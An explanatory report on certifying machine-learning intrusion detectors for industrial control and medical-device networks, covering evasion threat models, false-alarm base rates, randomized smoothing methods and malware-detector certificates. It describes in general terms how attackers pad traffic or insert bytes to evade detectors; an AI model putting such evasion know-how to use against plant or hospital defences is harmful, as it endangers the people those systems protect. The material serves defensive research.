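# Certifying learned intrusion detectors against evasion in industrial control and medical-device networks

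## What the detectors do, how they are evaded, and what a certificate could mean

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a computer or a network and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. Traditional detectors compare activity with a list of known attack patterns that specialists write by hand. A learned detector is a model trained on examples to label files, network traffic or the readings of a physical process as benign or malicious, or as normal or abnormal. Unlike a hand-written list, it may flag attacks that nobody has described yet. But training also fixes a boundary between benign and malicious, and an attacker can search for places where that boundary is wrong. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an attack so that a detector already in use misses it and the attack still works.

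Industrial control systems run power grids, water works, pipelines and factories, and medical-device networks connect a hospital's pumps, monitors and scanners. An intruder in either can hurt people as well as steal from them. Buyers and regulators of this equipment are used to asking for certificates, so it is natural for them to want one assuring them that a learned detector resists evasion. Whether anyone can honestly give that assurance depends a good deal on what an attacker can change and on what "certificate" means, since people use the word for at least three things.

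### Three kinds of detector

Malware detectors take a file as input, usually before anyone runs it, and convert it to a list of numbers. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked one Android malware detector, DREBIN, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. DREBIN records each permission, web address, text string or other component as 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. A linear model then computes a weighted sum of these entries.

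Detectors of malicious traffic mostly work on flows. A flow is a record of one exchange between two machines that gives the number of packets and bytes, the duration, and the variation in the gaps between packets. The record need not include the packets' contents, so detectors can use it even when the traffic is encrypted.

Process detectors work on the values that sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and motors that act on the process) report, rather than on files or packets. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such detectors against evasion, describes three stages. Preprocessing software cuts the stream of readings into time windows and extracts features from them. A model then scores each window, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Labelled examples of attacks are scarce in industrial data, so many developers train the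 model on normal operation alone. A common choice is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a window of readings and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on normal windows, it tends to rebuild abnormal ones badly, so the size of the error serves as a score for abnormality.

### In a water plant and in a hospital

Much of the research on process detectors uses data from one plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering the logic of industrial controllers, describes it as a scaled-down treatment works with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators. The first stage is a tank of raw water. According to *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025), a sensor at the top measures the water level, the inlet pipe has a motorised valve and a flow meter, and a pump on the outlet moves the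 water on towards purification. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and controls the valve and the pump.

The supervisory system, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the controllers. It collects data from all of them and shows it to the operators. The next layer up holds the site-wide databases of past readings, and the layer above that is the ordinary business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in the lead, uses this layering and places predictive models mainly in the lower, operational layers.

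A detector of malicious programs would typically run on the engineers' workstations and the servers, while a traffic detector would inspect a copy of the traffic between the layers. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the process detector receives its data from the supervisory system at fixed intervals. An attacker who alters a reading on its way from sensor to controller therefore alters both what the controller acts on and what the detector later receives. According to CISA, some newer controllers run small pre-trained models themselves for local anomaly detection. This moves the detector closer to the process, but it is still downstream of the sensor.

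A missed attack can disrupt the physical process. In the first stage of the SWaT water-treatment testbed, researchers opened the inlet valve when it should have stayed shut, and the tank overflowed. In a full-sized plant, the same kind of interference could affect chemical dosing. False alarms can also do harm. CISA warns that alarm errors can cause needless downtime or even safety incidents, and that they distract operators, which makes further mistakes more likely.

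Engineers can also check a physical process without a learned model, by using rules called process invariants. One such rule is that the water entering a tank, less the water leaving it, should match the change in level. Engineers can write these rules themselves or use software to mine them from records of normal running. The rules are attractive because an attacker cannot change the physics, but they cover only what the sensors measure. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks on SWaT. Attacks on stages without meters, and attacks that kept the readings within normal noise, broke no rules.

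A hospital has the same elements, but they are more loosely connected. Its devices include infusion pumps, patient monitors, ventilators and scanners. Pumps may take their drug limits from a server, monitors send readings to a central nursing station, scanners send images to an archive, and gateways copy much of this data into the patient record. Manufacturers usually control the software on these devices, so the hospital often cannot install a detector on them. Instead, the detector usually sits on the network and receives a copy of the traffic. A process detector has less predictable behavior to check against in a hospital, because a patient's pulse and blood pressure don't follow a rule as simple as the one relating a water tank's level to its inflow and outflow.

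In a hospital, a missed attack might silence a monitor, change a pump's setting or lock staff out of a scanner. A false alarm is comparatively harmless if a person checks it first. But if the network automatically cuts off any device the detector flags, a false alarm can disconnect a working monitor from the nurses who rely on it.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks on a model in use, such as evasion, from attacks on its training, such as poisoning. Poisoning corrupts the data on which engineers train or retrain a detector, so that the finished model contains the error the attacker wants. In practice, the two are linked by drift, the change over time in normal behaviour or in attacks that makes a trained model less accurate. Plants replace pumps and alter recipes, so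 CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new data. Each update gives attackers another chance to poison the data, and anything proved about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one.

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or trains a substitute model and hopes that inputs that evade the substitute will also evade the original. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its trained values. The threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can reach and can change.

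Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of the detector a certificate should assume an attacker has. Ghosh and colleagues list eight earlier evasion attacks on industrial detectors, five of which have a white-box version, and object that attackers rarely have full knowledge of the model in a working plant. Their own attacker can alter sensor readings but not commands to actuators, and can see whether the detector raises an alert, but does not know the model or how it divides up time. Even the ability to see alerts is a generous assumption, since each probe that triggers one in a real control room warns the staff. Pierazzi and colleagues instead assume perfect knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Their view seems safer for certification, because an attacker can buy and take apart the same product that hospitals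 buy. However, a detector may fail a white-box test even though no likely attacker could have beaten it.

An attacker may also want to trigger alarms rather than avoid them. Ghosh and colleagues include attacks that alter readings so that the detector raises too many false alarms, until operators stop responding and miss a real intrusion.

### The numbers and the things behind them

A model receives numbers that other software computed from a program or packets, and an attack that changes those numbers directly may correspond to nothing that anyone could build. Pierazzi and colleagues formalized this distinction. The problem space contains the real objects (working programs, packets, physical processes), and the feature space contains the lists of numbers. A mapping φ takes each object z to its list x, so φ(z) = x.

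A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the model labels x + δ benign. The attacker, or a researcher playing one, can often compute δ routinely by following the slope of the model's score downhill. A problem-space attack has to change the object z itself. In security, φ can seldom be inverted, and there may be no object whose features are x + δ.

A detector might flag a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, with a mean packet size of 500 bytes and a largest packet of 1,400. A calculation in feature space might then find that the detector would pass the flow if the mean were 350 and the largest packet 300, with the other figures unchanged. No real flow could match that record, because a mean cannot exceed the largest value and ten packets with a mean of 350 bytes total 3,500 bytes, not 5,000. A real sender could bring the mean down to 350 by adding six packets of 100 bytes, but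 the flow would then have 16 packets and 5,600 bytes, and its largest packet would still be 1,400. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the features of the real altered object are x + δ + η, where x is the original feature vector and δ is the intended change. The side effects may help or hinder the attacker, and in general nobody can compute them in advance.

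They also set out four constraints that a real altered object must meet:

- The attacker must have the means to make the change. For example, it may be possible to add material to a program but not to remove any.
- The object must still do its job, which for a malicious program means that it still does its harm.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary processing that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

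Network and process detectors use tabular data, which restricts the attacker further. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes features that an attacker cannot alter, values that must stay within a range, and features that depend on one another, like the mean and the total in the example above. Attack methods developed on images do not account for any of these restrictions. NIST cites two network security studies that found that such methods, applied unchanged, produce examples that could not exist. Ghosh and colleagues add a time constraint for process readings. Successive windows overlap, so the same reading appears in several of them, and the attacker cannot give it a different value in each.

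Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under real-world constraints on the features. The converse is false, because a feature-space attack may have no real counterpart. A successful feature-space attack is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a proof that no such attack exists would be strong evidence of safety, provided the proof covers every feature vector a real attacker could produce.

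The proviso is the most important part. Proofs commonly cover small changes because people do not notice small changes to an image. An attacker who pads a program with harmless code does not have that reason to keep the change small, and Pierazzi and colleagues find that a cap on the size of δ matters less for problem-space attacks. A proof about small changes may therefore cover flows that cannot exist while omitting programs that an attacker could write.

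### The alarm threshold

Each of these detectors flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of attacks flagged, but also the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs flagged. The false-positive rate matters far more than most people expect.

Suppose that a network produces a million flows a day, of which 20 are malicious, and that the detector flags all 20. Suppose also that its false-positive rate is 1%, which sounds respectable. One per cent of the 999,980 benign flows is about 10,000 false alarms. The staff then face some 10,020 alarms a day, of which 20 are real, or about 0.2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

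(0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002

The example's set-up comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which counts audit records (log entries of computer activity) rather than flows. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 benign records, about two thirds of alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, about 58% are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then.

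These figures are assumptions, and Axelsson calls them subjective. Software that groups many suspicious flows into one incident would spare the staff much of the work, and plant traffic is more regular than office traffic, which may allow a lower false-positive rate. These allowances don't change the direction of the result, because attacks are rare almost everywhere except in test data. About 12% of the points in SWaT's test data fall under attack, by the count in *SRLR*. On that data, about 93% of the alarms from a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be real. In the example above, only 0.2% of the same detector's alarms would be real. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, which means making this calculation for their own site before they believe a published score.

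Operators who are tired of false alarms will raise the threshold, and an attacker then has to change less to stay below it. A detector that flags everything cannot be evaded, but it is useless because its false-positive rate is 100%. A claim that a detector resists evasion therefore means little unless the false-positive rate at the same threshold is reported with it.

### What "certified" can mean

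In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model gives x + δ the same label as a particular input x for every change δ in a stated set. If the set contains all changes up to a certain size, the largest size the guarantee covers is called the certified radius. One way to obtain such a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority label. NIST counts randomized smoothing and formal verification of the model's output among the most promising defences against evasion, but notes that smoothing reduces accuracy and formal verification requires a great deal of computation.

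A certificate of this kind is exact but covers only one flow or file, so each new one needs its own certificate. If the model misclassifies x, the certificate guarantees only that it will give the same wrong answer for every input within the certified range. Outside images, the size of a change is also a doubtful measure of how much it matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed", which changes only one entry but makes the applicant's situation very different. NIST notes more generally that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on.

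A plant manager or hospital buyer is more likely to think of product certification, in which an authorised body examines a product against a standard and issues a formal finding that it conforms. The finding covers the whole product in a particular version and configuration. Evaluators may base it on tests and an inspection of how the maker works, and it need not include a mathematical proof. They can also grade it by attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. Learned detectors fit awkwardly into such a scheme because an owner who retrains the model every month strictly has a new product every month. Standards to certify against are also in short supply. CISA observes that current international standards for AI mostly address office-type computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

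A certificate can also mean an operator's documented argument, with evidence, that a whole system is safe enough to run. Safety engineers call this a safety case. The detector is only one part of the system, so the argument may hold even if the detector is easy to evade, as long as something else, such as a mechanical relief valve or a nurse who checks the dose, prevents the harm. Much of CISA's advice follows this approach. CISA asks operators to set in advance the thresholds at which they revert to systems without AI, and to plan for the model's failure as they would for any other fault.

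None of these implies another. A developer can hold a robustness certificate for every flow in a test set and still have a product that overwhelms its users with false alarms. An authorised body can certify a product without anyone having proved anything about it. An operator can soundly argue that a water works is safe even if its detector misses every attack. Much of the disagreement over certifying learned detectors arises because people have different meanings in mind, though some would remain even if they agreed on their terms.

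Supporters of proof want developers to state which changes an attacker can make, prove that none of them alters the detector's decisions, and certify only what they have proved. Supporters of graded testing want skilled evaluators to attack the product and certify the level of effort it withstood. Opponents of certification answer that attackers have beaten so many defences so soon after publication that any certificate against evasion would give buyers unjustified confidence. Others think resistance to evasion is the wrong thing to certify, and want the operator to show that the plant or hospital ward stays safe when the detector fails.

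## The case for proof: detectors of malicious traffic

Most defences against evasion rest on tests. Researchers harden a detector, attack it with the best methods they have, and report how many attacks fail. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, report that their method made network traffic classifiers 52.7% more robust without loss of accuracy, and that the gain extended to attackers they had not prepared for. Even a result this strong covers only the attacks that the researchers ran, and a real attacker may think of another.

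New attacks keep appearing. *Adversarial Pre-Padding* (2025) describes a way to pad traffic that cut the accuracy of classifiers built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, from 99% to as low as 25.68%. The method was meant to protect users from classifiers that spy on them, but a classifier that guards a hospital uses the same kind of data. Outside network traffic, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger white-box attacks left most deterministic defences of language models with nearly 0% robustness. Many attacks can still succeed even after sensible hardening. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained a traffic classifier on noisy copies of its data and then tried to disguise password-guessing traffic as something else. The retraining cut the success rates of two strong attacks from 100% to about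 40% and 85%.

Supporters of proof conclude that testing cannot end this cycle, but that a robustness certificate can, within its stated set of changes. A new attack is only a better way of searching for a change that fools the detector, and the certificate rules out any such change within the set. The attacker must then try changes outside the set, which may take more effort or spoil the attack. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, argues more narrowly that defences tested on particular attacks guarantee nothing about others. No single author holds the whole position. Researchers in this field supply theorems and experiments, but none of them proposes that an authorised body approve equipment for plants or hospitals on the basis of a proof.

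### How randomized smoothing works

Almost all proofs for traffic detectors use randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The method starts with an ordinary detector f and the feature list x of one flow, and has four steps.

1. Add random noise to the numbers in x and record the label that f gives the result. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Repeat this many times.
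2. Take the label with the most votes. This procedure is itself a new detector, g, which researchers call the smoothed detector.
3. Work out a lower bound p on the share of votes that the winning label would get if the voting went on for ever. The observed share may have been lucky, so p is somewhat lower, and it holds with a stated confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p exceeds one half, compute the certified radius. If it doesn't, abstain.

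For two classes, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. Then g keeps its label however an attacker alters the features, as long as the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 0.58. The formula is still safe with more than two classes, because it treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single other class.

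The formula holds because the cloud of noisy copies around the original flow x overlaps the cloud around the attacker's altered flow x + δ. f labels a point in the overlap the same way whichever cloud it came from, so the attacker can take away only a limited share of the votes. The loss is greatest when the boundary of f is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the winning share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In the example, the winner keeps at least 87% of the votes after a change of length 0.3, and at least 50% after a change of length 0.58. The argument assumes nothing about how f works inside, so it applies to any detector.

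The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. If 200 copies all get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.966, and with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed about 0.46. To reach p = 0.99, nearly 700 copies would all have to agree. A larger σ gives a longer radius for the same p, but it also obscures more of the information in x, so p tends to fall.

### Noise made for images

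The pixels of an image all measure the same thing on the same scale, so it makes sense to give each the same noise. The features of a flow are a mixture of durations, byte counts, packet counts and flags, and they follow different distributions. Wang and colleagues note that gaps between packets follow an exponential distribution and packet sizes do not. If the detector relies on a narrow difference in one feature, σ has to be small enough to preserve it, which also shrinks the certified range of every other feature.

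BARS fits the noise to each feature. In its simpler, linear version, feature i gets w_i times the standard noise, and the detector's label stays the same if that feature alone changes by at most w_iΦ⁻¹(p). An optimizer chooses the weights by moving noisy copies towards the detector's boundary, pulling back those that have crossed it and pushing out those that have not. A further search then sets the overall scale. Wang and colleagues tested this on three published systems: Kitsune, a group of autoencoders trained on benign traffic from a network of connected devices; CADE, which detects traffic unlike any class it was trained on; and ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes. The data for CADE and ACID came from IDS2018, which was recorded on a large test network.

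The linear version gave a larger mean radius than equal noise in all ten comparisons, with gains from 15% to almost fourfold. Some of the largest gains started from very small radii. For one flooding attack on CADE, the mean radius rose from 0.0035 to 0.0097. The mean also covers all features, so it can hide one with a small radius. For another flooding attack on ACID, the mean radius in the general version of BARS was 0.19, but the radius for the number of bytes in the sender's initial window was only 0.05. Li lists that feature among those a remote attacker sets directly.

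The general version lets the shape of the noise vary as well as its scale, and it produced the larger radii that Wang and colleagues emphasise. Its theorem is weaker than it looks because it compares the vote at x under one noise distribution with the vote at x + δ under another that depends on δ. In practice δ is unknown, so a working detector would use the same noise for both. In the linear version the two distributions are the same, so its smaller radii do carry the usual guarantee.

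For Kitsune, Wang and colleagues certify only traffic that the detector already passes as benign, since they expect attacks to lie far from the decision boundary. Such a certificate shows that small disturbances to a benign sample will not trigger a false alarm, but not that an attacker cannot make a malicious sample look benign. The Kitsune figures are therefore weak evidence about evasion, as similar figures would be for the many industrial detectors that learn from normal data alone.

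*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends BARS by using the slope of the smoothed detector's vote as well as its size to enlarge the certified region. It also adds guarantees for other measures of the size of a change, including a limit on each feature separately. On CADE and ACID, with three datasets drawn from the same 2018 collection, its mean radii exceeded those of BARS by between 0.03% and 7.49% in eight of nine comparisons and by 93.66% in the ninth. Most of these gains are too small to affect the case for certification. On CADE, certified accuracy stayed at 100% up to a radius of 0.4, whereas that of the earlier methods dropped sharply just past 0.15. *MARS* leaves structural changes, which add or remove parts of the input, to future work.

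Such changes are easy to make in traffic. Suppose a detector reads a flow as a sequence of packet sizes, say 60, 1,400, 60 and 1,400 bytes. Adding one 60-byte packet at the front changes the sequence to 60, 60, 1,400, 60 and 1,400. The sender has added only 60 bytes, but three of the original four positions now differ by 1,340 bytes each, which a radius measured position by position cannot cover.

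*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise that mimics an attacker padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones, so a single certified region covers all three changes in combination. This is much closer to the problem space than a radius over summary statistics. Yan and colleagues tested the method on six traffic models, which read flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes, using two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, and three published attacks. They report much stronger guarantees than BARS and two other smoothing methods gave, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic.

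Yan and colleagues also pair the certified model with an anomaly detector. The design is meant to keep slight alterations inside the certified region and catch heavy ones because they make the traffic look strange. They report a consistently high rate of successful defence across weak and strong attacks. But only the certified model has a proof behind it. The claim that heavy alterations look strange rests on tests, and the anomaly detector adds its own false positives.

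### Noise only where an attacker can reach

Li groups the features of a flow by what a remote attacker can control. The attacker directly controls some, such as the sizes and flags of the packets it sends. Others, such as the average rate of the whole flow, emerge only from sustained behaviour, and others depend on the remote machine or the network. Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing adds noise only to the directly controllable features, so its guarantee covers only changes to those features.

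The detectors are two open eight-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read a flow's features as text and name its traffic class. Li used three datasets: CIC-IDS-2018, in which 14 of 25 features are controllable; HIKARI-2021, with 25 of 82; and RT-IoT2022, with 27 of 83. The score is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test flows that the smoothed detector labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

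When models were trained only on clean data, certified accuracy at r = 0.05 was 14–33%, no better than guessing, in three of the four pairings of a model with CIC-IDS-2018 or HIKARI-2021, and 57% in the fourth. This experiment confined the noise to controllable features and only the training was standard, although Li's abstract attributes the figures to standard randomized smoothing. When Li added two noisy copies of each training example, certified accuracy on the same pairings rose to 68–100%.

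Most of the method's apparent advantage comes from how the model was trained. With LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, equal noise on every feature certified 4% of flows and the traffic-aware noise certified 76%, but the model had been trained only for noise on controllable features. When equal noise was used with a model trained for it, the lead shrank to 19 percentage points, and to 4 for Qwen3-8B. On HIKARI-2021, equal noise with matching training certified 99% of flows for LLaMA3-8B, compared with 82% for Li's method. Equal noise also gives the broader guarantee, since a radius over all features includes every change of the same length to the controllable ones. In another comparison, noise on randomly chosen features certified 72% of flows on average and noise on the controllable features certified 70%. The reason to choose the controllable features is therefore relevance rather than a higher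 score, because a guarantee about random features would be no use against an attacker who controls different ones.

### From a limit per feature to a radius

Threat models for traffic often limit each feature separately: the attacker may change any controllable feature by up to ε. Smoothing with normal noise limits the overall length of the change instead. To convert one into the other, suppose that the attacker pushes all d controllable features to the limit at once. The length of that change is the square root of dε², so a certificate covers every permitted change if its radius is at least

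R = ε√d

With ε = 0.05 and 14 features, this is 0.187. A certificate with a radius of only 0.05 would cover a change of about 0.013 in each of the 14. The same nominal limit becomes harder to certify as the attacker controls more features. Li reports certified accuracy at the converted radius, with σ = 0.25:

| Dataset and noisy copies per training example | Model | Radius needed for ε = 0.05 | Certified accuracy at that radius |
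|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, two copies | LLaMA3-8B | 0.187 | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, two copies | Qwen3-8B | 0.187 | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, two copies | LLaMA3-8B | 0.250 | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, two copies | Qwen3-8B | 0.250 | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022, two copies | LLaMA3-8B | 0.260 | 3.0% |
| RT-IoT2022, two copies | Qwen3-8B | 0.260 | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, four copies | LLaMA3-8B | 0.260 | 65.5% |
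| RT-IoT2022, four copies | Qwen3-8B | 0.260 | 64.9% |

Li's headline range of 55–100% comes from the first four rows. The method failed at first on RT-IoT2022, where the models had not learned to predict consistently under noise, and doubling the number of noisy copies fixed this. But on CIC-IDS-2018, using four copies lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy at r = 0.05 from 76% to 61%, so a developer would have to find the right settings for each network. RT-IoT2022 records many kinds of connected device, which makes it the closest of the three datasets to a hospital's network. Even with the extra copies, certified accuracy on RT-IoT2022 ranged from 18% to 100% across individual attack classes at the smaller radius of 0.05.

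Li's threat model also includes attackers who can change each feature by up to 0.15 or 0.30. Certifying a flow against the 0.15 attacker takes a radius of 0.56 on CIC-IDS-2018 and more on the other two datasets. With 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed about 0.46, so no flow could be certified against that attacker. Stronger noise raises this limit but can lower certified accuracy. At σ = 1, LLaMA3-8B's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, but its certified accuracy at r = 0.05 was 67%. More copies would also help, because the median radius in three of the first four pairings was already the value that a unanimous vote of 200 copies gives.

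These experiments are small, with 40 test flows for most classes and one training run per configuration. Li estimates the uncertainty for a single class at about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove a property of the original detector, without noise or voting. A verifier passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the neural network layer by layer, computing upper and lower bounds on every intermediate value. If the output bounds never cross the decision threshold, the property holds with certainty. Quick methods use loose bounds and may fail to prove a true property. More thorough methods split the range into many cases and check each one.

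Wang and colleagues compared three such verifiers with smoothing. On 1,000 Kitsune samples, the quick method, CROWN-IBP, took 194 seconds, and the slowest of the thorough ones, α-CROWN, took almost four hours. Ordinary smoothing took 13 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the verifiers because they had to run at 100 different sizes of change to trace a full curve. A single check would take roughly a hundredth of the time. None of the three worked on ACID, because that network contains sine functions for which nobody had worked out suitable bounds. Li adds that verifiers have not scaled to models with billions of parameters. A plant willing to run a small, plain network could still choose verification and avoid the element of chance in smoothing. Exact verification is also practical for detectors built from decision trees.

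### What the guarantee covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed detector g, not to the model f that the developer trained, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run g's vote on live traffic. Li's method calls an eight-billion-parameter model at least 200 times for each flow, or at least 200 million times a day on a network with a million daily flows, and Li accepts that this rules out real-time use. Smaller models make live voting feasible. Wang and colleagues certified Kitsune samples in about a hundredth of a second each, even with 10,000 noisy copies.

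Each certificate covers a single input, so a certified accuracy of 69% means only that the guarantee held for 69% of the test flows. Whether it holds for the next attack depends on how closely that attack resembles those flows. When Li took a model trained on HIKARI-2021 and certified it on CIC-IDS-2018, accuracy fell to 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. The model never abstained, and most of its predictions were wrong. Certified accuracy measured in a vendor's laboratory would therefore be of little use at a plant with different traffic.

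The certificate is still somewhat useful on a live network, where the operator sees only the flow that arrives and does not know whether someone has altered it. If g labels a flow benign with a radius of 0.3, then g would also have passed every other flow within 0.3 of it, so the flow cannot be a slightly altered version of one that g would have flagged. A benign label with a small radius is more suspicious. Wang and colleagues used this to build an alarm for ACID. In its linear form, the alarm caught 92% of the botnet flows that they had altered to look benign, and 98% of its alerts were correct. The second figure would be much lower on a real network, where such flows are rare. An attacker who knows about the alarm can also try to alter a flow until it gets a benign label with a large radius. Attacks on image classifiers have produced wrong labels with large certified radii.

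The guarantee holds at 99.9% confidence, so the lower bound on the vote may be too high for up to one flow in 1,000, or about 1,000 flows a day on the network with a million daily flows. Few of those would be attacks, and more copies or a stricter confidence level would reduce the number. The proofs look cautious in practice. Li's smoothed detectors withstood 91–100% of attacks transferred from a substitute model, while their certified accuracy in the same tests was only 59–82%. Li warns that the two percentages have different denominators, and the attacks may have been weak.

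The most serious limit is the set of changes the guarantee covers. Li counts the flags in a packet's header as directly controllable by an attacker. Each flag is either 0 or 1, but Li treats it as a continuous number and observes that a change smaller than 0.5 cannot flip it. An attacker who flips a flag moves x by 1, more than twice the largest radius available at σ = 0.25, so the guarantee does not cover this change. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a guarantee for inputs that mix continuous and discrete values, which Li leaves to future work, but they designed it for models in general, not for traffic.

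Side effects are a further problem because Li's theorem requires every feature that is not directly controllable to stay exactly the same. An attacker who sends more packets in the same time also raises the flow's average rate, which Li classes as only indirectly controllable. In Pierazzi and colleagues' notation, the real flow is x + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η is its side effects, but the proof covers only x + δ. Equal noise on all features would cover both changes if their combined length stayed within the certified radius. CertTA avoids the problem by working directly with packets.

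Supporters of proof can reply that a proof's assumptions are written down, so others can find and close the gaps. Yan and colleagues closed one by including inserted packets in the certified set, and Delattre and colleagues have done the same for discrete values. But in both cases someone first had to notice a change that earlier proofs had left out, and the mathematics doesn't show that there are no others. An attacker who finds another omitted change can use it to evade the detector even though the proof is still valid.

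## The case for proof: detectors of malicious programs

Certificates for traffic detectors assume a limit on how far an attacker can move a flow's features. Such a limit is hard to justify for programs, because an attacker can make any change that leaves a malicious file able to run and do its harm, even one that doubles its size. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that ready-made tools can add whole sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program) without affecting what the program does.

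Counting changes still has some merit. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that many attacks make one small edit after another, so the number of edited bytes rises roughly with the attacker's effort. But an attacker who adds a section can insert thousands of bytes in one step. The protection a guarantee gives therefore depends heavily on which limit its designer chooses.

### Votes over windows

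One choice is to limit where the attacker can write. In 2023 Saha and colleagues published DRSM, which cuts a program into windows of equal length and labels each one separately with a version of MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. The file gets the label with the most votes. Gibert and colleagues (2024) also let windows vote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. A file has few enough windows for the detector to classify them all, so the guarantee is exact, unlike one from randomized smoothing.

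Suppose a malicious program of 1,000,000 bytes is divided into windows of 10,000 bytes, giving 100 votes, of which 80 are for malicious and 20 for benign. An attacker then overwrites one continuous block of 50,000 bytes. The block fills five windows if it starts at a boundary and touches six if it doesn't, so at worst six votes change and the count becomes 74 to 26. The attacker would have to change 30 windows to force a tie. A block of 280,000 bytes, or 28% of the file, can touch at most 29, so no single block of that size can change the decision.

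Bytes added at the end create new votes without changing the existing ones. In the same example, the attacker could append 590,000 bytes, and even if all 59 new windows voted benign, the malicious votes would still lead 80 to 79. Gibert and colleagues also certify insertions inside the file, where counting is harder because every later window starts at a different byte, and may vote differently, unless the inserted length is a whole number of windows. Even with a unanimous vote, no certificate of this kind can cover a block that overwrites half the file or an addition as long as the file.

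These are very large changes, but the guarantee depends on the altered bytes lying together. An attacker who edits only 30 bytes, one in each of 30 windows, may still change 30 votes. Huang and colleagues object that research on evading malware detectors seldom assumes an attacker confined to one block, and that many published attacks would break the guarantee. Window voting may also miss some undisguised malware. If a small malicious routine sits inside a large legitimate program, most windows contain nothing suspicious, and the vote is likely to label the program benign.

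### Guarantees that count edits

*RS-Del* allows a limited number of edits anywhere in the file. It measures them by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability q, and uses MalConv to label what remains of each copy. As with traffic, the detector returns the majority label, and a lower bound on that label's share of the votes determines the certified radius.

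Random deletion protects against all three kinds of edit. Suppose that an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability qʳ the deletions happen to remove all of them, and what remains is then exactly what would have remained of the original file. The attack can change the label only in the other cases. If the malicious share of the vote was μ, it is still at least μ − 1 + qʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions do no more damage than this, so the file stays above one half as long as r is no larger than

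r = log(1.5 − μ) / log q

With q = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, the radius is 119 bytes. The table below shows the method's results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column is the formula's value for a unanimous vote.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
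| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
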